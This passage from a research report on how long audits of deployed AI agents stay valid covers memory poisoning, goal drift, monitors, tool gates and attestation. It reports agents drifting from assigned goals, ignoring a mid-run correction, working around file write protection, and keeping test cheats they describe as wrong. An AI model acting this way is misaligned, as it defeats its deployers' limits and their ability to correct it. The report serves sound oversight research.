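The hysteresis ratio is the share of the change that remains after someone restores the visible instruction. A ratio of 0 means the agent returned to its old behaviour, and a ratio of 1 means restoring the instruction had no effect. Here the ratio is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68, so about two-thirds of the change remained.

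The edit probably didn't cause all of this. While the agent was building up its memory, simulated users told it that they wanted quick answers with few caveats, and one asked it to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". An agent that still answers quickly after the restoration is doing what its users asked. It might have done the same if nobody had edited its description, but Tallam didn't test an agent that received the same requests under the original description.

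Tallam then ran a second pilot with 240 replies from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used no model as judge. Instead, a program converted each reply into an embedding and measured its distance from the reply that the unedited agent with no memory had given to the same task. The ratio of the distance after restoring the description to the distance before averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

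Tallam acknowledges that any added context might shift the replies this much, but the problem seems to go further. The memory in this pilot was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, written by Tallam in advance and unrelated to the edit. The restored agent therefore received its original description plus those 50 notes, just as it would have if nobody had edited anything. The pilot shows that irrelevant notes can shift an agent's replies, but it can't show that the edit had a lasting effect. With GPT-4o mini, the notes alone shifted the replies about as much (0.149) as the edit alone (0.153).

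Tallam has planned a 2,700-reply study that adds two comparisons: filler text as long as the memory, and an agent with both its description restored and its memory cleared.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) has a better control for added context. It compares an agent's tool calls with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories, and measures the share of settings in each call that change for the worse. Subtracting the neutral result from the biased one leaves the effect of the bias. If neutral memories worsen one setting in ten and biased memories worsen four in ten, the drift is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Biased memories caused drift in every model tested, even when they were only a small fraction of the memories retrieved. The content of memories therefore matters, as well as the amount of text they add.

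### Restoring everything

The model keeps nothing between calls. If the wholesaler restores the prompt and all of the agent's stored notes, and the provider still serves the same model in the same way, the model receives the same input as it did at the audit. Its replies may still vary at random, but their probabilities are the same. Tallam makes this point about the planned study, in which restoring the description and clearing the memory produces a request identical to the original. The ratio of 0.68 therefore describes a partial rollback and isn't evidence that an agent's past has permanently changed it.

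A complete rollback is difficult. Agents can spread what they learn over many kinds of file, as they did on Moltbook, so restoring one memory file might miss most of it. The restocking agent may also have left comments in order records or sent emails to suppliers, and it will read these again. The warehouse will still hold any excess stock, though a bounded agent should see that stock and order nothing until it sells.

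The wholesaler would also lose the useful things the agent has learned, such as which suppliers deliver late. If the manager keeps praising discounts, the restored agent will collect the same examples again. The wholesaler would have to change the feedback too, or at least make the agent record quiet nights as successes.

### Keeping the memory but limiting its influence

Researchers have tested several less drastic measures. The results in the table come from different experiments, so the sizes of the improvements aren't directly comparable.

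| Measure | What it was meant to reduce | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that memories are only for reference (Shao and colleagues) | Unsafe answers in the 40 cases, average | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Safety guidelines in the prompt (Xie and colleagues) | Unsafe advice in the first round, average | 76.2% | 55.5% |
| Tools to check and correct memories (Xie and colleagues) | Unsafe advice in the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 19% |
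| Owner's approval before changing memory or identity files (Wang and colleagues) | Malicious changes that the agent saved, average | 87% | 5% |

A reminder in the prompt adds almost no overhead, and the coding agent solved just as many programming problems with it, but its effect is inconsistent. When Liu and colleagues tried such a reminder, GPT-5.2's unsafe answers fell from 100 per cent to zero in the sales cases but stayed at 100 per cent in the service cases. Kimi K2's unsafe answers in the sales cases rose from 80 to 100 per cent, a difference of only two cases. The safety guidelines that Xie and colleagues added made almost no difference on tasks with tools.

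Letting the agent correct its memories worked better, but most models got worse at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on. Correction might also do little for the restocking agent, because its notes are all true. The supplier did offer a discount and the manager did praise the order, but the notes mislead by leaving out the 90 ordinary nights.

Outsiders can also plant false notes in an agent's memory, and the agent may later treat them like any other notes. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues told OpenClaw agents to wait for their owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files. This stopped most of the malicious changes, but it also cut the share of legitimate updates the agents saved from 100 per cent to about 6 per cent. For the wholesaler, a rule that blocks this many legitimate updates would be little better than making the memory read-only.

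Another approach is to leave the memory alone and monitor what the agent does with it. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and blocks suspicious outputs. On Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did better on agents that had changed their memory, stopping 88.9 per cent of their harmful outputs. The deployer needs access to the agent's full reasoning to use the monitor, but the provider of Grok 4.3 encrypts it.

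*DriftGuard* (2026) looks for the memory responsible by comparing paired runs with and without that memory's influence. It checks whether the agent's next action differs in its tool, arguments or sequence of steps, and then whether the difference affects security or the success of the task. The wholesaler could similarly simulate one night's order with and without the discount notes. If removing the notes reduces the order for a product from 900 units to 180, they are the likely cause of the larger order, even though each of them is true. Removing only one of eight notes that all favour discounts might change nothing, so the wholesaler would have to remove them as a group.

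## Do these changes make a bounded agent open-ended?

If the restocking agent orders 900 units of a product when 180 would do, you can't tell from the order alone what has changed. The agent may have misread the stock list, it may now be aiming for fuller shelves, or it may no longer have an upper limit on stock. People often call all three "drift", but only the loss of the limit makes a bounded agent open-ended.

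| Outcome | What the restocking agent would do | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance | Miscount, and order too much one night and too little the next | At 400 units, whenever it counts correctly |
| A different but still limited goal | Keep 600 to 900 units of each product | At 900 units |
| Loss of the limit | Buy more whenever a supplier offers a discount | When the money or time runs out, or a person steps in |

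An auditor could tell an agent with a higher but fixed target from one without a limit by simulating a night when every product already has 900 units in stock and a supplier offers a discount. The first agent would order nothing, while the second would buy more.

Much of the evidence on long-running agents concerns worse performance. The prompt line that shortened Claude Code's replies made it worse at coding but gave it no new aim. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes similar failures in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. Such a loop would be expensive for a real business, but it doesn't show that the agent has taken on an open-ended goal.

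### A simulated fund with two possible goals

To test for a change of goal, researchers need a task in which each action clearly serves one goal or another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put a model in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The simulation offered stocks that each suited only one of these goals. Each step was one trading quarter.

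For 30 quarters, the agent received emails and news articles with arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch. Arike and colleagues measured how far the share of money it invested in line with its own goal fell below the share in a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

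The agents also drifted after pursuing a temporary goal, and the longer they pursued it, the more they drifted. In this version, the agent first had to make money as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the first phase, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The drift came more from failing to sell the old, profitable stocks than from buying new ones.

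Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. The restocking agent would show this if it first sought discounts to save money on stock it needed, but later bought stock just to get the discounts.

Their follow-up tests suggest that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour rather than forgetting a distant instruction. When the researchers replaced the first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, drift was much lower in most cases. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, so the researchers call it suggestive.

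### Measuring drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models with a simpler score, which describes the portfolio at a given moment:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the money invested in line with the goal, M is the money invested against it, and T is the total budget. If the agent has invested 70 of 100 units in line with its goal and 30 against it, the difference is 40, or 0.4 of the total, so the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. A score of 0 means the agent follows its goal perfectly, and 1 means it has put everything into the opposite goal.

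When the agent invests its whole budget, the score is the share it invested against the goal. But uninvested money also raises the score. An agent that invests 60 units in line with its goal and leaves 40 uninvested scores 0.2, the same as one that invests 80 in line with its goal and 20 against it. So a middling score can come from worse performance as well as from a different goal.

The score can't measure the loss of a limit, because neither goal set a level of profit or emissions cuts that counted as enough. Only the budget and the number of quarters were fixed. An agent that switched goals therefore had an open-ended goal both before and after the switch.

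### Taking over from a weaker model

Menon and colleagues found that, under the original kind of pressure, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted from the profit goal. The newer models they tested all held it for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. These were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without "thinking", the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

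The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking Gemini, both steady in their own runs, continued the drift and generally increased it. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but had trouble getting the portfolio back in line with it. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered fully.

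In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal of reducing emissions for 32 quarters, then ran for another ten in which it should have returned to pursuing profit. Of the models that took over after that, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero goal drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. The same behavior could equally come from an agent that has the right goal but only partly carries it out.

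Menon and colleagues also tried a hospital emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Deaths among critical patients and messages from administrators pushed it towards ranking by medical need. The drift score was the share of possible ranking errors that the agent made. Most newer models resisted the pressure over 45 steps, though the non-thinking Gemini and the thinking Claude resisted it less well. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under the same pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. In this test, drift also means treating the sickest patients first, so a high score isn't always bad for the patients.

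These experiments are small, with ten runs per condition for the fund and five for the emergency room. If a model keeps its goal in all ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it keeps its goal in all five, the rate could be as high as 45 per cent. The first takeover test also used a single GPT-4o mini history, so another history might have produced a different ranking of the models.

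*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later benchmark in which 2026 models took over sessions from a weaker model that had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. The new model had to check the work, repair it and tell the team. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81 per cent of these tests, compared with 97 per cent when they started the same tasks themselves. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64 per cent.

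Most failures were in coding. The five models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. The model often described the cheat as wrong but kept it anyway. In a small follow-up, a new model shown exactly what its predecessor had changed nearly always restored an edited test, but it still usually kept code written to pass a faulty test. These results are evidence of uncorrected faults more than of a new goal. For the restocking agent, the equivalent would be a new model that notes that an order for 3,000 units is unnecessary and then sends it.

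Habits can pass from one model to another too. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had open models take over from each other partway through a series of related tasks. In online shopping, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The researchers measured the agents' habits and task success, so the result doesn't show that they overspent.

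If the wholesaler changes models between two nights, the new model starts with the notes but not the old conversation, which avoids part of the problem. The risk is greater when software switches models in the middle of a run, because the new model receives everything the old one wrote. Choi and colleagues found that summarising the history reduced the transfer of habits. Summarising raised the average score from 23.7 to 29.9 per cent when the larger Qwen model took over from the smaller one, but cut it from 28.6 to 14.7 per cent when the smaller model took over, because the raw history had been helping the smaller model. A deployer moving to a cheaper, weaker model might therefore do better to keep the full history, if that history is sound.

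### Correcting an agent in the middle of a run

Menon and colleagues also tested a deliberate change of goal. An agent spent 15 quarters maximising profit, and the researchers then rewrote its system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions. They sent no message announcing the change. The agent ran for ten more quarters on the same model.

Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal. The thinking Claude and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new one. The researchers can't tell whether the two that failed missed the new prompt or gave more weight to the long history of pursuing profit.

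Suppose an employee sees the restocking agent chasing discounts at 2 a.m. and restores the certified prompt while it is running. The model's context still contains half a night of discount-hunting, so the agent may continue. Ending the run and starting a new one would be safer. This agent would lose almost nothing in a restart, but one that works in a single session for weeks would lose much more. Even a new session starts with the old notes, which can preserve some of the behaviour, as the memory experiments showed.

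An agent that never drifts could cause the opposite problem. Menon and colleagues point out that today's agents struggle to pursue any goal steadily over a long period, and that this currently limits the risk from deception and manipulation. An agent without that weakness might also lack corrigibility, the readiness to let people correct or redirect it. If someone gave it the wrong goal, it would keep that goal just as steadily.

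The results don't show a simple trade-off between resisting drift and accepting new instructions. GPT-5.1 resisted drift and accepted the new prompt. Qwen3-235B picked up another model's drift and ignored the correction, perhaps because in both cases it continued whatever its history contained. An auditor should therefore test both whether an agent resists unwanted pressure and whether it accepts a legitimate change of instructions, because passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

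### Losing the limit itself

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a model can stop keeping to a limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had to keep a level close to a target, much as the restocking agent keeps stock within a band. At each step the model chose how much to add, and the level also moved up or down at random. The model couldn't remove anything, so after overshooting it had to wait. It earned a point for each unit added, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance.

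Both models largely succeeded when they had a single level to control. With two independent levels, they often did well for a while and then drove one of the levels far above its target. The table follows the second level in one of GPT-4o mini's worst runs.

| Step | Units added | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 8 | 5 | +5 |
| 26 | 20 | +284 |
| 35 | 35 | +418 |
| 45 | 80 | +955 |
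| 99 | 325 | +10,984 |

At step 99 the model earned 325 points for what it added and lost 109,840 for being above the target. Adding nothing would have scored higher, so the model wasn't exploiting a loophole in the scoring. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest two explanations, neither of which they have tested. The model may have been copying its own recent actions, much as Arike and colleagues suspect, or falling back on a general tendency to maximise.

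This counts as losing the limit in the sense that matters here, but the evidence is thin. The two models are small and old, each had only ten runs of 100 steps per task, and the researchers picked out striking examples without reporting how many runs failed. The restocking agent has 40 levels to control instead of two, which might make the problem worse. But it starts each night without the previous night's conversation, so it could copy a pattern of growing orders only from its notes or the order records.

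Current models are much better at keeping a goal over long tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built computer games over several hours and roughly a thousand model calls. A model reviewed samples of their work and judged that 99.7 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions, all of GPT-6 Astra's and 96.1 per cent of Kimi K3's still served the task. On the largest games, Kimi K3's lowest score came in the first quarter of the run, so its lapses didn't build up over time.

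Most of Kimi K3's lapses concerned rules about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan. Excluding these lapses raises its score to 99.3 per cent. This is reassuring evidence that agents remember what they are building, but the restocking agent's limits are closer to rules about how to work. An agent could remember that it manages stock and still order too much. Also, nobody was pressing the game-building agents to do something else.

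### Why agents might tend towards open-endedness

Even if models hold their goals well, the people and software around an agent could push it in one direction. A customer who finds an empty shelf complains the same day, so the manager tells the agent to order more, but excess stock goes unnoticed until somebody adds up the storage costs. If the wholesaler corrects shortages faster than surpluses, its prompt edits will gradually loosen the upper limit. Memory can add to this because it keeps what earned praise.

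The agent may also treat a limit as an obstacle to its task. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a model continue real coding sessions and set up situations where an agent might overstep. The three agents averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10, so they usually did little or nothing wrong. But some worked around a file's write protection to finish the user's task. An explicit written ban stopped this completely in GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not in Kimi K3.

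These agents were still trying to finish a limited task, so their behaviour isn't open-ended. Working around obstacles becomes more worrying if the task no longer has an end point, because the agent will keep meeting new obstacles.

Deleting a limit from the prompt can have a similar effect. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) compared pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code went beyond its task in 17.1 per cent of runs without that statement and in none with it. *The Horizon Gap* warns that constraints can also be lost by accident, when software compresses a long history to make room and silently erases them.

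### Why they might not

The experiments show drift in several directions, not always towards "more". Arike and colleagues pushed agents from a profit goal to an emissions goal and the reverse. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and argued against it in code comments. GPT-5 mini had a rule to save time by skipping a security check. By the ninth task it was breaking that rule in all ten runs, and so doing more checking than its instructions allowed. It rarely drifted the other way. Grok Code Fast 1, however, sometimes stopped anonymizing user records in response to such comments.

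The direction seems to depend on which values a model's training has favoured and which values the surrounding text appeals to. This is only partly reassuring for the wholesaler. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. "Customers will go without" appeals to helpfulness and pushes orders up. A note about food going to waste could push them down.

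Drift may also level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on task. They modelled the change from one turn to the next as a + bD, where D is the current distance. If b is negative, a large distance tends to shrink, and D settles at −a/b, where the change is zero. For a small Llama model, they estimated that D settles at 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered this to 17.6.

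The conversations were short and the models small, so the results are weak evidence about months of work. Steady behaviour can also have growing consequences. If the restocking agent settled into ordering ten units a night more than the wholesaler sells, its drift would be constant, but the warehouse would hold 3,650 extra units after a year.

Agents mostly respect clearly stated limits. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested each of three coding products on 128 requests. With the original wording, the products made changes the user had not authorised in 13, 54 and 24 of the tasks. When the requests also stated what was in scope, this happened in none of them. Together with Qu's result, this suggests that losing the sentence that states a limit is a bigger danger than an agent gradually ceasing to follow it.

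External caps, such as the ordering tool's monthly limit, still apply even if the agent's goal changes. They limit the damage but don't make the agent bounded again, because an agent that has lost its stock limit could still spend the full $50,000 every month.

Much therefore depends on whether deployers notice excess as quickly as shortage. If the wholesaler tracks storage costs as closely as lost sales, its corrections should push the agent back towards the band from both sides. Otherwise, even a model that follows every instruction can become open-ended through a series of reasonable edits. This prediction is based on how businesses often work, and none of these experiments tested it.

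### No measurements over months

No published field study has measured whether bounded agents lose their limits over months of ordinary use. The experiments on Moltbook lasted between two days and a week, and the longest goal-drift runs in this report cover a few dozen simulated quarters. MJ Rathbun ran for longer than laboratory agents usually do, but its operator had given it no end point, so its run can't show whether a bounded agent loses one.

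Such a study would have to be fairly large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that agents like the restocking agent exceed their limits on at most one night in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 nights without a breach, for example from 33 agents running for three months. They would need more agents to find out whether the risk rises from the first month to the third, and a longer study to detect a change that usually takes a year to appear.

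## Can a point-in-time audit still tell us anything?

There is no field data on how often bounded agents lose their limits, so the wholesaler can't look up how long an audit of the restocking agent stays valid. There are strong reasons to assume it isn't long. The audited agent may no longer exist, since only one of the four models in Facchini's first round was still available under its old name a year later. A reader can't tell this from the audit report, because its figures don't change when the provider swaps the model. The wholesaler also doesn't control when the provider swaps it, even though the wholesaler is responsible for the agent's orders.

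Facchini traces the last problem to an assumption behind most audits, that the party explaining a system also controls it. Accountability means that one party must explain its conduct to another, such as a regulator, which can ask questions and impose consequences. This works if the assumption holds, but a company that buys access to a model has to explain a system that the provider controls. Proposals for continuous auditing inside the company don't solve this, because the company neither makes the provider's changes nor sees them happen.

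Researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence about agents stays valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern and found 105 on how agents behave and 14 on whether the evidence stays valid over time. They add that a claim can go stale "without the system ever failing a release-time test". For example, the restocking agent, given its original notes, could pass the original 200 simulated nights again on the same day that its current notes lead it to order 900 units.

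These are good reasons to reject a certificate with no date and no conditions. But they apply more strongly to some limits than to others, and some findings in an audit report can remain valid after the model is replaced.

### Where a property resides and who can change it

Facchini uses "temporal validity" for the period in which an audit result still describes what the audited name returns. In the study's theory of evidence anchoring, this period depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models trained on similar data, and on whether the accountable organisation or somebody else decides when the model changes. Evidence lasts if the auditor ties it to the model or class that has the property, and if the party relying on the evidence controls the changes.

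The answers can combine in four ways. The restocking agent could fit any of them, depending on which property the auditor examines and where the wholesaler runs the model.

| | Wholesaler decides when the model changes | Provider decides when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Property of one model | The wholesaler runs an open-weight model on its own server. A finding that this model stops at 400 units lasts until the wholesaler replaces it. | The same finding about a model reached through a provider can lapse on any night, without notice. |
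| Property of a whole class | Most models tend to copy whatever earned praise in their notes. The tendency probably survives a change of model, and the wholesaler can measure it again before switching. | The tendency probably survives the provider's swap, but the old measurement of its strength doesn't. |

Facchini tested only one of the four cases, a class-wide property in models that providers control, so the other three remain theoretical. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs of the experiment, and the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and business pitch. The direction of the bias was therefore consistent, but its average size ranged from 0.17 to 0.72 standard deviations, depending on the model.

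An agent complicates this scheme in two ways. It writes its own notes every night, so neither the wholesaler nor the provider decides on each change. And the ordering tool enforces the monthly spending cap, so the cap isn't part of any model. An auditor should therefore ask the two questions about each limit separately instead of once about the whole agent.

### Is boundedness a property of a class?

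Much of what bounds the restocking agent, such as the 400-unit figure and the 20-minute limit on each run, is specific to one configuration rather than common to a class of models. By contrast, if every model kept to the limits in its prompt, an auditor could establish that once and ignore later swaps.

Models could share a tendency to respect stated limits. Three coding products provide some evidence for this, since they stopped making unauthorised changes when the request spelled out its scope. Other results differ a great deal between models. GPT-5.1 recovered from another model's goal drift while Qwen3-235B continued it, and AISI found that a model's capability doesn't predict how often it cheats.

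A finding about a class of models is also too coarse for a stock limit. Knowing that every model favours elite founders is useful even if the amount varies, but knowing that models generally respect limits is much less so, because the wholesaler needs to know whether its own agent will break one every week or once in ten years. Even if an auditor tested ten successive models and all kept to 400 units, the next could still fail, because ten successes are too few to rule out a high failure rate and developers deliberately change how they train each model.

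Class-wide evidence is more helpful for weaknesses. Ten of the 11 models that Liu and colleagues tested gave mostly unsafe customer service answers after reading biased records. An auditor can reasonably assume that the next model will do the same until a test shows otherwise, and ask for protection that doesn't depend on the model. This is the safer assumption because, if it's wrong, the wholesaler has only paid for an unnecessary precaution. If the auditor wrongly assumes that the model is safe, the wholesaler may not find out until the warehouse is full.

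An audit's finding that an agent stays within its limits applies mostly to the configuration that was audited. For that finding to last, the auditor has to keep the configuration fixed or enforce the limits outside the model.

### Freezing the configuration

An audit's findings still hold for the agent the auditor examined, so the wholesaler could keep running that agent. Facchini notes that the classic audit still works if an organisation hosts an open-weight model itself, because then nobody else can change the model.

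*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that lets a provider offer similar assurance without disclosing its model. The auditor and the provider load the tests and the model into a trusted execution environment. The hardware runs the tests and signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. This record goes into a public log. When a customer later sends a prompt, the environment checks that the loaded model matches the logged hash and stops if it doesn't. Otherwise, it signs the reply together with the audit score. The customer can then verify that the audited model produced that reply, which a dated report can't show.

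The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors. This cost about 22 times as much as using a graphics chip and was roughly 100 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics chips with the necessary security features.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for the restocking agent. Every session in this design starts without stored data, so that one user's text can't leak to another. The wholesaler could send the agent's notes with each prompt, and the signature would cover them as part of the input. But the signature would only prove which notes the model received, not that the auditor had tested the agent with similar notes.

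### Limits outside the model

A limit in the ordering tool can hold even if the model changes. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves which rules a program can guarantee if it can inspect and block each tool call before the call takes effect. The program can enforce a rule without ever blocking a permitted action if every violation happens at a definite step and the program can recognise that step from the actions so far. The proof covers any sequence of proposed actions, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which model proposes them or what its notes contain.

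Ray's running example is an assistant that can make payments, with a daily cap for each recipient. The gate keeps a running total and allows a payment only if it would keep that total within the cap. The restocking agent's monthly limit works the same way. If the agent has already spent $47,000, the tool rejects any order over $3,000.

The wholesaler could also move the upper stock limit from the prompt into the tool. The tool would refuse any order that brings a product's total, including current stock and units already on order, above 400. An auditor could check this rule by reading and testing a short piece of code, and wouldn't need to check it again if the model changed.

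A gate can't enforce the lower limit of 200 units in the same way, because it can refuse an order but can't make the agent place one. Ray shows that a gate also can't guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. And a gate needs accurate data. If the database lists 150 units but the warehouse holds 600, the tool will accept an order for another 250.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures how well such gates work with different models. A language model turns written policies into rules, which an ordinary program then enforces without a language model. In simulated airline customer service, an agent running on a 26-billion-parameter model broke the policy in 66.3 per cent of the tool calls that changed a record. The gate reduced this to 2.6 per cent. With an unrelated model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same rules reduced violations from 86.9 to 7.1 per cent. The 7.1 per cent is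 imprecise because it represents only two violations in 28 calls, but the drop is large enough to support the idea that an external limit still works after a change of model.

The gate also refused some legitimate work. In a banking test without any attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent, although with only 16 different tasks this could be chance. Many of the draft rules were faulty. One required customers to identify themselves before any action, which blocked the tools the agent needed to identify them. The checking program repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the draft airline rules because they would not have worked. An auditor therefore has to test the gate as well as the agent, but doesn't need to retest the gate's rules just because the model has changed.

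### How quickly a certificate goes stale

An audit loses value over time for limits that depend on the model, the prompt or the agent's notes. A simple expiry model with invented inputs illustrates how much the interval between audits could matter.

Suppose that an audit leaves the agent compliant. Breaches then begin at random, at an average rate of r a year, and a breach lasts until the next audit, T years later. The chance that the agent is in breach at time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the expected share of time in breach:

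1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If 12 changes a year reach the agent and each has a 5 per cent chance of breaking compliance, r is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. With yearly audits, T is 1 and the share is 1 − (1 − 0.549) / 0.6, or about 25 per cent. With quarterly audits, T is 0.25 and the share is about 7 per cent. The table shows how much these results depend on the 5 per cent figure, which nobody has measured.

| Chance that a change breaks compliance | Yearly audits | Quarterly audits | Monthly audits |
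|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 25% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 62% | 25% | 9% |

When rT is small, the share of time in breach is close to rT/2, because a breach begins on average halfway between two audits. Halving the interval then roughly halves that share. Making each change safer also reduces it, and cutting the risk per change from 5 to 1 per cent reduces it slightly more than moving from yearly to quarterly audits.

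Several of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. It overstates the problem if a breach ends early, as one did when Anthropic removed a harmful line from Claude Code's prompt after four days. It understates the problem if an audit misses a breach, or if the auditor restores the prompt but leaves the notes that the agent wrote under the altered one. Changes also tend to happen together, as when a new model requires new sampling settings, so the risks aren't independent.

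Memory fits the constant-rate model worst. The notes change every night, so there is no obvious way to count changes, and the risk depends on what has accumulated. Shao and colleagues saw their customer service agent collapse suddenly after a long steady period, which doesn't look like a constant rate.

Suppose the restocking agent's notes always cause it to overbuy after 300 nights. With yearly audits, it spends the last 65 nights of the year in breach, or 18 per cent of the time. Quarterly audits that leave the notes alone don't shorten the breach, because the agent passes on days 91, 182 and 273, before the overbuying starts. Quarterly audits that clear the notes prevent the breach, but they also delete what the agent has learned about its suppliers. For changes caused by memory, the number of audits may therefore matter less than whether the auditor tests the agent with the notes it is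 likely to have later.

### Certifying how the deployer handles change

An auditor can also examine how the wholesaler handles changes, including whether anyone reads the retirement notices, who approves prompt edits, and who can stop the agent at night. These findings describe people and procedures, so they can remain true when the model changes.

In the expiry model, a good procedure lowers r. Suppose the wholesaler retests the agent before nine of the 12 changes take effect, and the retests catch every problem. Only the other three changes, which could be ones the provider never announced, then carry a risk. This lowers r from 0.6 to 0.15 and cuts the time in breach under yearly audits from 25 to 7 per cent. Quarterly audits with no retests in between would give the same result.

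Facchini recommends tying new audits to events that change the model instead of to a fixed interval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, goes further with "live certification". A certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review. Deciding what counts as material is difficult, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus on this yet.

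The restocking agent's certificate could state when each finding expires. The finding about the monthly cap would remain valid until somebody changes the ordering tool, and the one about the 400-unit limit until the model, prompt or software changes. If the auditor had tested the agent with up to 60 nights of notes, the finding about memory would expire on night 61.

A procedure can also fail, as xAI's did when Grok's old instructions returned less than two months after the company promised stricter checks. An auditor would need to read the wholesaler's written procedure and also see how the wholesaler handled some real changes.

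### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that it presented as support for moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof comes from one of its senior scientists. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers guardrails that decide whether a policy forbids a given prompt, and adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to them. The argument has four steps:

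1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is therefore true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n bits.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the guardrail's checker accepts a proof of that statement for some prompt, and then outputs the prompt. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to store the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits.
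4. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would have produced a prompt that no short program can produce. The checker therefore never confirms the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

The proof doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about how long a program must be to output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail could fail to confirm that statement and still block the prompt. A guardrail that refuses every prompt would be useless, but no prompt could evade it, and the proof doesn't rule it out.

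The practical conclusion is plausible for other reasons. Vassilev describes attackers who hide a forbidden request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters, and there are endless ways to rephrase a request. NIST advises continually searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

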